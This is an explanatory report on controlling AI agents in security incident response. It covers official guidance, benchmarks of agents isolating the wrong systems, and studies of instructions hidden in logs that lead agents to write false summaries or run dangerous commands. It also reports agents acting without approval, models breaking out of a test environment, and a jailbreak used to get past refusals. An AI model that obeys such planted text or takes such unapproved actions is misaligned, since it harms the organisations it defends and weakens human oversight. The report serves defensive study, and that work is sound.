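# Controls for AI agents in security incident response: identity, permissions, evidence handling and human approval

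## Incident response and what AI agents do in it

Incident response means detecting, investigating, containing and recovering from a security intrusion. In larger organisations it usually falls to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the organisation's systems for attacks and handles the alerts. Some SOCs now hand part of the work to a response agent, a language model that uses tools to investigate incidents and may also carry out response actions, such as cutting a laptop off the network or disabling an account. An agent that can act this way may stop an intrusion in seconds, but it can take a healthy server offline just as quickly, so security teams use controls to limit what it can log in to, which tools it can call and which actions it can take without a person's approval.

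### From alert to report

The usual American reference for incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from NIST, the US government's standards institute. NIST announced the third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, on 3 April 2025 (NIST, 2025). The 2012 version described a self-contained cycle that a separate team ran, at a time when most incidents were over within a day or two. In the new revision, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) write that recovery now often takes weeks or months and involves people across the organisation. They also dropped the detailed technical instructions because those change too quickly for a fixed document.

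An event is anything observable that happens on a computer system, such as a login or a software update. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks or threatens to break law or security policy. Staff in a security operations centre (SOC) spend much of their time telling the two apart.

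In an invented example, an employee receives an email that imitates her company's IT helpdesk. She types her password into a fake login page and opens an attachment, which installs malware on her laptop, LT-204. The attacker then uses her account and the infected laptop to reach FS-1, the file server where the company keeps its contracts and payroll.

All of this leaves telemetry, meaning the logs, alerts and other records that systems produce and responders read. Three kinds of software help the SOC use it.

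- A log-search system, which the trade calls SIEM (security information and event management), collects logs from across the organisation in one searchable place and raises alerts when they match a rule.
- An endpoint tool, or EDR (endpoint detection and response), runs on each laptop and server, records what programs do there and can cut the machine off the network on command.
- A scripted playbook, which usually runs on a SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response), carries out a list of steps that somebody wrote in advance.

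A junior analyst is normally the first human to look at an alert. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes four tiers: Tier 1 sorts alerts, Tier 2 investigates the serious ones, Tier 3 takes major incidents and hunts for intruders that alerts have missed, and Tier 4 manages the centre. Sorting, or triage, means checking that the alert is real and estimating how bad and how urgent it is. Nelson and colleagues advise ranking incidents by factors such as how critical the affected system is, how far the attacker has got and how hard recovery would be, rather than handling them in order of arrival. An alert on FS-1 would therefore rank well ahead of one on a spare test machine.

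Investigation then establishes the sequence of events, the systems involved and the root cause. In the example, the analyst must trace the strange program on LT-204 to the stolen account, and the account to FS-1. An analyst who stops at the laptop leaves the attacker on the server, and Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on systems nobody checked. They treat the data responders collect as evidence even when prosecution is unlikely, and ask responders to preserve its integrity and provenance and to record their own actions.

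The next step is containment, which means changing live systems to try to stop the attacker. Here the SOC might isolate LT-204, disable the employee's account and perhaps disconnect FS-1. Automation at this stage is not new. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting security products automatically quarantine malware or move a compromised machine to an isolated network. They also firmly recommend that incident handlers can still choose and perform containment by hand. They say that an incident response policy normally states which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and that senior leaders may reserve the decision to shut down a critical service.

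Eradication removes what the attacker left behind, such as the malware and the stolen password that still works. Recovery restores systems, from backups if necessary. Someone checks the backups for signs of compromise before they are used, and the owner of FS-1 confirms that it works again after the restore. Finally, the team writes an after-action report on the incident, the response and the lessons.

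### A loop instead of a script

A phishing playbook might look up the sender, find everyone else who received the message, delete it from their inboxes, reset the passwords of those who clicked and open a ticket. Its author fixed the steps and branches before the incident began, so a reviewer can read the whole playbook in advance and know everything it could do. However, it will never check a file server such as FS-1 unless its author included a step for file servers.

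A response agent works in a loop, which *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes as observing, reasoning and acting. The agent reads the alert about LT-204. The model determines what information is needed next and writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The call might request a search of the log system for every login by the employee's account since yesterday. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The result shows a login to FS-1 at three in the morning, so the model requests the server's file-access records. The loop repeats until the model writes up its findings or requests a containment action.

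Nobody had to write a step for checking FS-1. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also means that no reviewer can list beforehand what the agent will do. Anything the agent reads can change its next action, and during an intrusion some of what it reads comes from the intruder.

Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers, published between January 2023 and March 2026, on agents for all kinds of security work, from testing defences to staffing a SOC. They conclude that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour. They add that success at the final task does not show whether an agent stayed within its scope or used the evidence faithfully. Because the review covers academic papers, it is a weaker guide to the controls in commercial products.

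### Three ways the agent can do harm

Suppose the agent in the example can search logs, isolate machines and disable accounts.

The agent may mistake normal activity for an attack. FS-1 sends a large encrypted backup to another site every night, which looks much like data theft to an agent that does not know the schedule. If the agent isolates FS-1, nobody can open a contract in the morning. In this variant the attacker never got past the laptop, so isolating FS-1 is false containment, which means a containment action against a system or account that was not part of the attack. Researchers have begun to measure how often agents do this.

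An attacker may steer the agent by planting text in the phishing email, a file name on LT-204 or a log field, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. This technique is known as indirect prompt injection. The attacker might write that the IT department has already cleared LT-204 and that the case can be closed, or might point the agent at a healthy machine.

Somebody may also misuse the agent's access. An attacker who finds its login credentials can disable the accounts of the analysts looking for him, and the logs will show the trusted agent doing it. An employee who is allowed to talk to the agent but not to disable accounts could ask it to disable them for him.

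These harms need different remedies. A more accurate model would misjudge backups less often, but it would not protect against a thief who uses the agent's stolen credentials without using the model. Limits on access cap the damage in all three cases.

### What SOC staff delegate and what they fear

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, August 2026) is the best recent account of how SOC staff see these tools. It is based on interviews, averaging 79 minutes, with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026: seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red teamers (staff who attack their own organisation to test it) and six managers or security chiefs. Each participant listed possible uses of language models on a shared whiteboard, placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against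 it. The interviewer presented five known risks of language models for rating only after these exercises.

The tasks participants were happy to delegate were mostly reading and writing. Almost all found the models helpful for summarising threat intelligence, the large volume of published information about attackers and their methods. Incident reports also scored high on impact and feasibility. One engineer, whose SOC was testing automated report text at the time of the interview, later told the researchers that it had gone into production. Most participants rejected the models for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis.

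Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost all the interviews. Participants feared that an analyst used to good answers would accept a bad one and miss a real attack. One SOC manager said that when the tool works, someone skips a review because that is easier, then skips it again, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. The same manager worried about wrong containment, such as blocking a legitimate partner's domain or isolating a critical server, and had seen a model repeatedly flag the organisation's nightly backups as suspicious.

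The staff disagreed about automated response. One analyst considered automated actions too risky. Another thought delay was more dangerous and said a mistaken account lockout is "not a big deal" because an administrator can reverse it the next day. The security chiefs leaned towards automation because of the volume of alerts. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used a language model to handle alerts about accounts that log in from two places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time between logins.

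A majority also wanted the models to err towards false alarms. That is sensible for alerts, since a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes to check, while the company may lose its data if an intrusion is missed. The same reasoning does not apply to an agent that can act, because the company loses its file server if the agent acts on a false alarm about FS-1.

Thurner and colleagues recorded participants' perceptions and did not test any tools. The participants volunteered for a study about language models, came mostly from Western Europe and talked largely about general-purpose chatbots, so the results apply only indirectly to response agents with live access. The earliest interviews are also old for this technology, and some complaints about model quality may be out of date. The finding of a gap between advice and practice seems more reliable. For instance, nearly every participant proposed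 having the model retrieve trusted documents before answering, but only one reported doing it.

### The official advice, and why incident response strains it

Governments have been more cautious than the security chiefs. In May 2026, six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, wrote it with the American agencies CISA and NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for organisations of all kinds and names five categories of risk. The last column of the table applies each category to the invented case.

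| Risk category | What the agencies mean by it | In the LT-204 case |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals or imitates its identity | The agent can disable any account in the company, though this incident concerns one |
| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, permission checks that run only at start-up, weak separation between environments | The agent keeps its access to FS-1 after an administrator has withdrawn permission |
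| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives its operators or follows an attacker's manipulation | Told to bring down the number of alerts, the agent switches off the rule that raises them |
| Structural | Errors spread through connected agents and tools | One agent invents a login record and another isolates a machine because of it |
| Accountability | Nobody can reconstruct why the system acted | Several agents worked the case and their logs do not show which one chose to isolate FS-1 |

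The categories overlap. Under behaviour, the agencies describe an insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The case could also go under privilege, since an agent without write access to those logs could not have deleted them.

The general advice is that organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They should start small and extend an agent's autonomy as evidence accumulates.

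Two months later, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) was more hopeful about using agents in cyber defence. Its notice of 24 July was prompted by an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were undergoing a test of cyber capability, with the usual deployment safeguards deliberately switched off. ASD still judged that agents could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". It kept the advice to start with lower-risk uses and to require human approval for high-impact actions.

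Taken literally, the low-risk rule would keep agents out of most incident response. Even an agent that only reads handles sensitive material. Nelson and colleagues point out that incident records can describe unrepaired weaknesses and recent breaches, and can name employees who may have misbehaved. An agent that contains an intrusion changes live systems, sometimes critical ones, before all the facts are known. The work is also urgent, and attackers who use AI leave defenders less time to respond, according to *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, a guide for security leaders from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). In the guide, ASD envisages AI that triages alerts and runs several playbooks at once at machine speed, which is hard to describe as a low-risk, non-sensitive task.

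ASD addresses this by assessing risk according to the action. In the same guide, the AI proposes containment in uncertain cases for human responders to review, and a person approves high-impact or state-changing actions. The Five Eyes guidance also provides a basis for this approach, since it asks organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Under this approach, an agent can search the logs for the stolen account without approval, provided its access to them is narrow. Isolating LT-204 disrupts one employee's work for a morning and takes one command to reverse, while isolating FS-1 affects everyone who needs a contract or a payslip.

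Requiring human approval for state-changing actions loses some of the speed that made agents attractive. Even isolating a laptop needs approval, and the approver may be asleep at three in the morning. Whether a SOC can safely let the agent isolate laptops without approval depends largely on how often it isolates the wrong one.

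## How often agents act on the wrong system

Most tests of language models in security end with an answer, such as a label on an alert or a written diagnosis. Measuring false containment requires giving the agent working containment tools and knowing exactly which machines and accounts the attacker used. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) did this in a simulator, and its results are the most direct evidence on whether an agent that can isolate machines picks the right ones.

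### An attack in fifteen steps

The simulated attacker goes through five fixed stages. It sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches data and tries to send it out. A language model plays the attacker, but ordinary code limits it to moves that are valid at each stage. The attack continues while the agent investigates. The story is almost the same as that of LT-204 and FS-1.

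The agent can search logs and open an email or alert. It can also isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account, and it finishes by submitting a report. An episode lasts 15 steps by default. The records contain planted text meant to steer the agent, so OpenSec tests judgement and resistance to indirect prompt injection together.

Barnes scored what each agent did and ignored what it wrote about containment. In the LT-204 case, an agent would gain points for isolating the laptop and resetting the stolen account, and lose points for also isolating a healthy print server. It would gain nothing for recommending in its report that somebody isolate the laptop.

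Four of the measures bear on containment:

- The containment rate is the share of episodes in which the agent took at least one containment action.
- The false positive rate is the share of episodes in which it took at least one wrong containment action.
- The evidence-gated action rate is the share of containment actions before which the agent had fetched trusted evidence about that particular target.
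- The time to first containment is the number of the step at which the agent first took a containment action.

The "false positive rate" here counts episodes, so an agent that isolates one healthy machine in an episode scores the same as an agent that isolates five. The term usually means the share of harmless cases that a test flags as harmful.

Barnes ran four models on 40 episodes each at "standard" difficulty. The fourth column below is the ratio of the two columns before it.

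| Model | Took a containment action | Took a wrong one | Wrong, as a share of episodes with any containment | Evidence-gated action rate | First containment (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

All four models identified the real threat whenever they acted, and their mistakes came from acting on other targets as well. They took 0.42 to 0.44 wrong actions for each correct one, so roughly three in ten of their actions were wrong. Barnes describes this as a failure of restraint rather than detection.

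Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks much more careful than GPT-5.2, and Barnes calls it "partially calibrated", but most of its advantage comes from acting less often. It took containment actions in 25 episodes and made a mistake in 18 of them (72%). In the other 15 episodes it contained nothing, although a real attacker was present. A SOC that chose this model for its low false positive rate would wrongly isolate fewer systems but leave more intrusions uninterrupted.

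Forty episodes leave considerable uncertainty. For an observed share p in n episodes, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to put a margin of error on a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

This gives intervals of about 68% to 91% for GPT-5.2 and 31% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These do not overlap, so the difference is probably real. The intervals for Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 overlap with both, and their ranks could easily change in a second run.

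Barnes lists 20 standard scenarios in the evaluation set but reports 40 standard episodes. If each scenario ran twice, the episodes are not independent. In the worst case, where both runs of a scenario always end the same way, the intervals widen to about 61% to 93% and 26% to 66%, and they overlap. An earlier version of the paper reported higher rates, so a figure quoted from OpenSec is hard to interpret without knowing which version it came from.

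Later runs on other models did not produce better results. A public leaderboard for the same test, *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), added Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 in February, and the false positive rates of its six models ranged from 45% to 97.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate and acted in every episode. In another run by the same author, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a wrong action in 92.5% of episodes, compared with 45% for its predecessor. It had fetched trusted evidence before 72% of its containment actions, a higher share than any other model, so looking up a machine before isolating it evidently does not ensure that there are grounds to isolate it.

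Barnes measured injection separately, counting a violation when the agent made a tool call containing something that appeared only in the planted text, such as a domain name. Obvious attempts to override the agent's instructions had violation rates of 0% to 7%, compared with 15% to 25% for text written to look like ordinary security material and 0% to 10% for complex or multilingual text. GPT-5.2 was the most susceptible to text disguised as security material. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second at 20% despite having the lowest false positive rate, so a model with few false positives is not necessarily resistant to injection. The injections can explain some of the wrong containment actions, but the violation rates are too low to explain most of them.

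### How far to trust the numbers

One person designed and ran OpenSec, on a single family of attacks. The prompt lists all the containment tools and shows how to call them, which may encourage the agent to use them. A SOC could write a stricter prompt that requires specific evidence before each isolation, but the results do not show how much that would help.

The settings may also have held some models back. According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index*, the runs did not set any reasoning option, so Kimi K2.5 reasoned before answering by default, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did not. A company that deploys an agent would probably switch reasoning on. During development, Barnes also found that models were less willing to act when the simulator's records lacked realistic details about their source.

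An agent loses half a point for each wrong containment action, up to a cap, but loses nothing for letting the attacker continue. DeepSeek 3.2 earned the highest total score despite taking wrong actions in 65% of its episodes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned the lowest. Barnes acknowledges that the total score is not enough to judge whether a model is ready for deployment. A small model that Barnes trained on this scoring system acted in 75% of episodes and made a mistake in 70%.

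There is no human baseline, and an analyst limited to 15 steps, with incomplete logs and an attacker still moving between machines, might also isolate too much. Some of the counted errors may be defensible. GPT-5.2 repeatedly isolated the second machine the attacker reaches, which some responders would call a sensible precaution, though it also blocked harmless billing and HR domains.

The most serious limitation for a SOC is that every episode apparently contains an attack, while real security teams spend most of their time on alerts that turn out to be harmless. OpenSec does not measure how often an agent would isolate FS-1 on a night with no attack because it mistook a backup for theft, so its percentages cannot be converted into wrong isolations per month.

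### Harmless alerts and missed attacks

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models could tell real attacks from false alarms. Each model was given 135 network alerts with the captured traffic, of which 80 were false alarms and 55 were real attacks. GPT-5 recognised all 80 false alarms and 52 of the attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 73 of the false alarms and 54 of the attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, recognised only 46 of the false alarms.

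Accuracy at sorting alerts is a poor guide to how an agent will use an isolation tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misjudged 9% of harmless alerts in the alert test, where it had to answer one question about one file. It took a wrong containment action in 45% of OpenSec episodes, where it had to choose among many possible targets while the attack progressed and some of the evidence was planted.

When most alerts are harmless, even a small error rate can isolate many healthy machines. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 harmless alerts a day and lets the agent isolate a machine whenever it judges an alert to be real. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rate of 7 in 80, the agent would isolate about 88 healthy machines a day. GPT-5 made no mistakes of this kind, but with only 80 cases, the 95% Wilson interval has an upper bound of 4.6%, or 46 machines a day. The alerts came from two public research datasets, one of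 them from 2017, and traffic in a real company is messier.

The larger part of the same benchmark tests investigation. Jajodia and colleagues assembled 25 incidents from training platforms for security analysts and broke them into 229 questions. Eleven models used ordinary forensic tools to examine memory images, malware, network captures and logs. The standard was that of a junior analyst.

| Model | Incidents with every question right | Average share of questions right |
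|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 of 25 | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 25 | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 of 25 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 3 of 25 | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 25 | 7% |

The two columns differ partly because the questions depend on each other. An agent that cannot extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic will also fail the questions about what the PDF did. For the two best models, more than half of the failures were wrong answers rather than giving up or running out of turns. Wrong answers are more dangerous before a containment action, because nobody has a reason to stop an agent that confidently names the wrong server.

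The researchers also made the work easier than it is in a SOC by supplying the questions, such as whether the stolen account reached FS-1. In a SOC, a response agent has to think of such questions itself. GPT-5 stopped with policy errors unless the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, and a SOC is unlikely to want to depend on one.

A newer benchmark, *SecRespond* (2026), covers the whole response after a break-in. It tests 23 models in ten simulated cloud environments, and three language models grade them against 280 checkpoints written by security experts. The agents reliably found problems that had already raised an alert, but they struggled to look for others and to finish the clean-up. In the LT-204 case, an agent that behaved this way would deal with the laptop but could easily leave the attacker on FS-1.

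*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) shows the risk of missing an attack most clearly. It simulates a large technology company, with 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembles them, including nightly backups and incident responders at work. A detection system passed its alerts to a language model, which could close those it classified as benign. Gemini 4, one of the newest models in any of these tests, cut false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day. But it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the detection system had found, so no analyst would have seen them. A smaller Gemini model did the same for 17 attacks.

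These errors are the opposite of OpenSec's, and they are a reason not to treat restraint as good in itself. The results also depended on which decisions the model was allowed to make. In a later test, fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let Gemini 4 close others only when it reported high confidence. It missed none of the 25 attacks that then depended on its decision, but it missed four in three new simulations.

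All of this comes from one author's simulation with unusually complete logs, and Canale regards its favourable results as best cases.

### Plans for real incidents

Other researchers have tested the plan that a model proposes, without letting it act. Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, built an agent around a fairly small model of 14 billion parameters, which they trained further on 50,000 examples. It works in a cycle:

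1. The model reads the logs and estimates which of six goals the response has reached: containing the attack, assessing it, preserving evidence, evicting the attacker, hardening the system and restoring service.
2. It proposes three possible next actions.
3. For each action it simulates three ways the recovery might continue, and it chooses the action with the shortest average time.
4. It compares the alerts it predicted with those that actually arrive. If they differ too much, GPT-5.2 suggests a different explanation of what the attacker is doing.

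On incident logs from four datasets, the agent's recovery was up to 23% faster than with DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or OpenAI's o3. Recovery time is measured in points rather than minutes. Each action adds one point, an unnecessary action adds one more, and a failed recovery adds 20. Isolating a healthy FS-1 would therefore add no more points than running a redundant scan. GPT-5.2 both assists the agent and classifies its actions as necessary or unnecessary for scoring.

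Gao and colleagues report that their agent took 20 minutes on average to produce a five-action plan on one high-end graphics processor, which is slow for containment. The agent plans by predicting what will happen next, and its predictions were weakest during normal activity, when it should do nothing. Its F1 score, which combines how many predictions were right with how many real alerts they covered, was 0.57 out of 1 for alerts during normal activity, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 for the four most common groups of attack tactics.

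*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to field data. It compares the actions analysts recorded in 200 closed incidents at a working financial-sector SOC with plans by GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose from five actions: collecting evidence, isolating a machine, resetting administrator passwords, blocking an outgoing address and restoring a machine. Each model wrote two plans per incident, one with the SOC's approval rules in the prompt and one without, for a total of 800 plans, none of which were carried out.

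The paper does not give a false containment rate, but its counts allow a rough comparison. If each of the 191 isolations in the analysts' records belongs to a different incident, the analysts isolated a machine in all but nine incidents. The models proposed isolation about as often in those nine incidents as in the other 191. They included it in 35 of 36 plans (97%) for the nine and 721 of 764 (94%) for the rest.

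Nine incidents are too few to estimate a reliable rate, and the analysts may have been wrong to hold back. Still, the pattern is consistent with OpenSec's results, and it comes from real incidents, with no scenario planted to provoke the model.

Barbieri and colleagues measured whether the plans broke the SOC's rules. A plan counted as a violation if it included isolating or restoring a machine without approval on record. With no rules in the prompt, 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's plans and 54% of GPT-5.2's were violations. Adding the rules lowered GPT-5.2's share slightly, to 47%, but raised Claude's to 87%. Of the 466 unapproved actions, 431 were restorations, which did not appear in the analysts' records. Restoring LT-204 too early could destroy the evidence of how the attacker got in.

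The analysts had no violations, but the comparison is biased in their favor because the researchers had no approval logs to check and inferred approval from the type of task the analyst had recorded. The incidents also came from one institution and were chosen for variety, so the rates are not representative of a typical week there.

None of these studies followed a response agent that isolates machines in a working SOC. A security team can better estimate the error rate in its own environment by having the agent record the containment actions it would take, without the tools to take them, and comparing these with its analysts' decisions. The trial has to include harmless alerts and run for a long time. Barbieri and colleagues calculate that zero violations in 200 incidents is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.9%. By the same method, the agent would need about 380 decisions without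 a mistake to lower that limit to 1%. The team would have to restart the count with a new model, given how differently Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 behaved in OpenSec.

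## Instructions hidden in logs, alerts and emails

Attackers write some of the text that responders read. A login record contains the user name that somebody typed, a web server's log contains the page that a visitor requested, and a phishing alert quotes the email. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes the same problem in cloud storage, where whoever requests a file chooses the file name in the request and the browser string, a label that identifies the requesting software. If the provider records both unchanged, every program that reads the log also reads the attacker's words.

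A response agent has to read logs, alerts and emails because they contain much of the evidence. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the company used language models to reconstruct about 17,600 of the intruder's actions. Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the safety filters of hosted commercial models blocked the attack code in the evidence, so Hugging Face ran its own analysis agents.

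### How a user name reaches the model

The attacker on LT-204 could try to log in to FS-1 and type a sentence addressed to an AI model in the user name field.

1. FS-1 rejects the login and writes a failed-login record. The server fills in the time and the network address of the machine that connected, and copies the user name as typed.
2. The log-search system stores the record with millions of others. It treats the name as a string of characters, so nothing happens yet.
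3. The response agent, investigating the stolen account, requests all failed logins on FS-1 since yesterday.
4. The search tool returns the record. The software around the model adds it to the model's input, after the SOC's standing instructions and the analyst's question.
5. The model processes all of this as one stretch of text. It may treat the sentence in the user-name field as evidence, or it may obey it.

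Step 4 crosses a trust boundary, a point where data need checking because they pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. The attacker can get that far with a failed login, without a password or access to the log system.

Planted text can cause an agent to make a harmful tool call or write a false summary that hides the attack or blames the wrong machine. An agent with read-only access can still write a false summary. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's conference poster on tests at a large company, adds that planted text can prevent the agent from reaching any conclusion.

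### False summaries

In September 2025, SpiderLabs, the research team of the security company LevelBlue, demonstrated that instructions hidden in logs can make AI summaries false. In *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a consultant planted instructions in the browser string of a web request and in the user name of a failed server login. Two different models, which the company does not name, then summarised the logs. Both followed the instructions and replaced the attacker's network address with an invented one, without mentioning the change.

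LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* followed in January 2026 with a test on Windows. The consultant found that a failed-login event kept 120 characters in the user-name field and another 120 in the domain field, which left room for an instruction even though documentation limits Windows user names to 20 characters. The planted text made the model attribute the failed login to an unrelated payroll workstation, which could send an analyst to the wrong machine while the attack continued. Microsoft replied that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. That is defensible, because a log that cut short what the attacker typed would lose evidence, and the weakness is in the software that feeds the field to a model.

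LevelBlue showed one successful output per test but gave no success rates. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured success rates for one model, GPT-4o-mini. They generated records of six kinds of attack and planted text in one field of each. The model had to classify the record, summarise it or recommend a response. Each combination of task, planted text and defence used 120 malicious records and 80 harmless ones.

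The best-known form of injection, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, never worked in classification and worked in at most 15% of summaries. Instructions made to look like encoded data never worked at all. Two other kinds worked much more often. One claimed to come from someone in authority, such as a SOC administrator, and the other imitated the end of the log and added a verdict, as if the analysis were finished. The table gives the share of malicious records on which each succeeded.

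| Task and planted text | No defence | Fields labelled untrusted | Labels and keyword filter | Labels and fixed answer options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, imitated log ending | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated log ending | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
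| Recommendation, imitated log ending | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The margin of error is 7 to 9 percentage points, so chance may explain some of the differences between defences, but it does not explain the vulnerability of summaries. In the 96% case, the model left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. It almost never called the record harmless outright, so a monitor that searches summaries for the word "benign" would miss nearly all of these failures.

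Pandey and Bhujang report that the average success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with the strongest one. These averages include the two kinds of text that rarely work. An attacker who picks the best kind for the task would still succeed against 38% of summaries under the strongest defence. The logs were synthetic and GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so the rates may not carry over to the models a SOC would choose now.

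The number of records given to the model also matters. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested five small open models on a system that searches the logs for relevant excerpts and then asks the model to summarise them. The planted text, again in the browser string, was meant to make the model list an outsider's email address in the summary as the contact for the incident. This worked in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%).

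The attack succeeded 60.4% of the time when one of ten log records was poisoned, and 55.6% of the time when the planted text was disguised as a security event. These two of the nine conditions produced 290 of the 362 successes. With one poisoned record among 50, the planted text reached the model every time but never worked. With one among 100, the search never retrieved the poisoned record, so the 0% success rate doesn't measure the models' resistance. The overall success rate of 16.1% therefore depends mostly on which conditions the testers chose.

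Small batches are common in incident response. For example, a query for failed logins on FS-1 between 2 and 4 a.m. may return ten records. However, the test prompt did not warn the models that log text was untrusted, and a SOC with a larger model and a better prompt would probably see lower rates.

### Harmful tool calls

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that read cloud logs to diagnose faults and can run commands to fix them. Incident response agents have a different job, but they also read data, diagnose a problem and act on it. Of the benchmark's 42 texts, 32 contain a planted command and ten are harmless controls. Some of the planted commands would give an account more permissions, copy data out, or download and run a program. The test software intercepted every command, so none took effect.

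Eight models each received the 32 planted texts five times with each version of the prompt, for 160 runs per model per version. One version allowed the model to run commands to investigate and fix problems. Another instructed it to report its findings without executing any fixes. The table counts a planted command only if it was the first dangerous command the model issued and matched the planted text word for word.

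| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran the planted command when told not to execute fixes | Ran a dangerous command on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
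| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The instruction not to execute fixes worked well for every model except Llama. It suits an agent that only investigates, but a SOC cannot use it if it wants the agent to isolate LT-204. A model that disregards the instruction also still has the tools to execute fixes.

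Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the runs with planted text and in none of the runs on harmless records. The planted text apparently still influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless records as on records with planted text, so most of its risk did not come from the attacker.

Models often recognised an attack and acted on it anyway. Sonnet identified the planted text in 72% of runs, including some in which it then ran a dangerous command. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious web address from the planted command and ran the rest, which changed a production setting. In five attempts with each type of text, GPT-4o always resisted a crude override but always obeyed a text that cited an invented company procedure.

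Sonnet's failure rate of zero is less certain than it looks. With no failures in n independent runs, the upper limit of a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). Shah uses n = 160 and gets 2.3%, but counting each of the 32 texts only once raises the limit to about 11%.

A more elaborate attack succeeded far more often. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that maintain web applications, using only the access an outsider has. Their program sent malformed requests until the application logged errors containing the planted text. That text gave a plausible but false cause for the errors and a matching fix, such as installing an older database version with a known weakness. The volume of errors also triggered the alert that started the agent, so the attacker could largely decide when the agent would read the text.

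The researchers ran 180 trials across three applications, two kinds of agent and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The agent adopted the attacker's fix in 90% of them. The researchers then replaced the tailored text with ten stock injections and ran each three times on the setup that had been easiest to attack. All of these failed, and the agent often reported them as malicious. A SOC that tests its agent only with well-known injection phrases would seriously underestimate its vulnerability to tailored attacks.

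In one run the agent also looked up the exact version of the web server, which was not in the planted text, and cited it as the cause, so a true detail supported the false diagnosis. An attacker could use the same method against the agent in the LT-204 case by planting a record that blames a healthy backup server and recommends isolating it. The analyst asked to approve the isolation would see a wrong diagnosis supported by accurate facts about the server.

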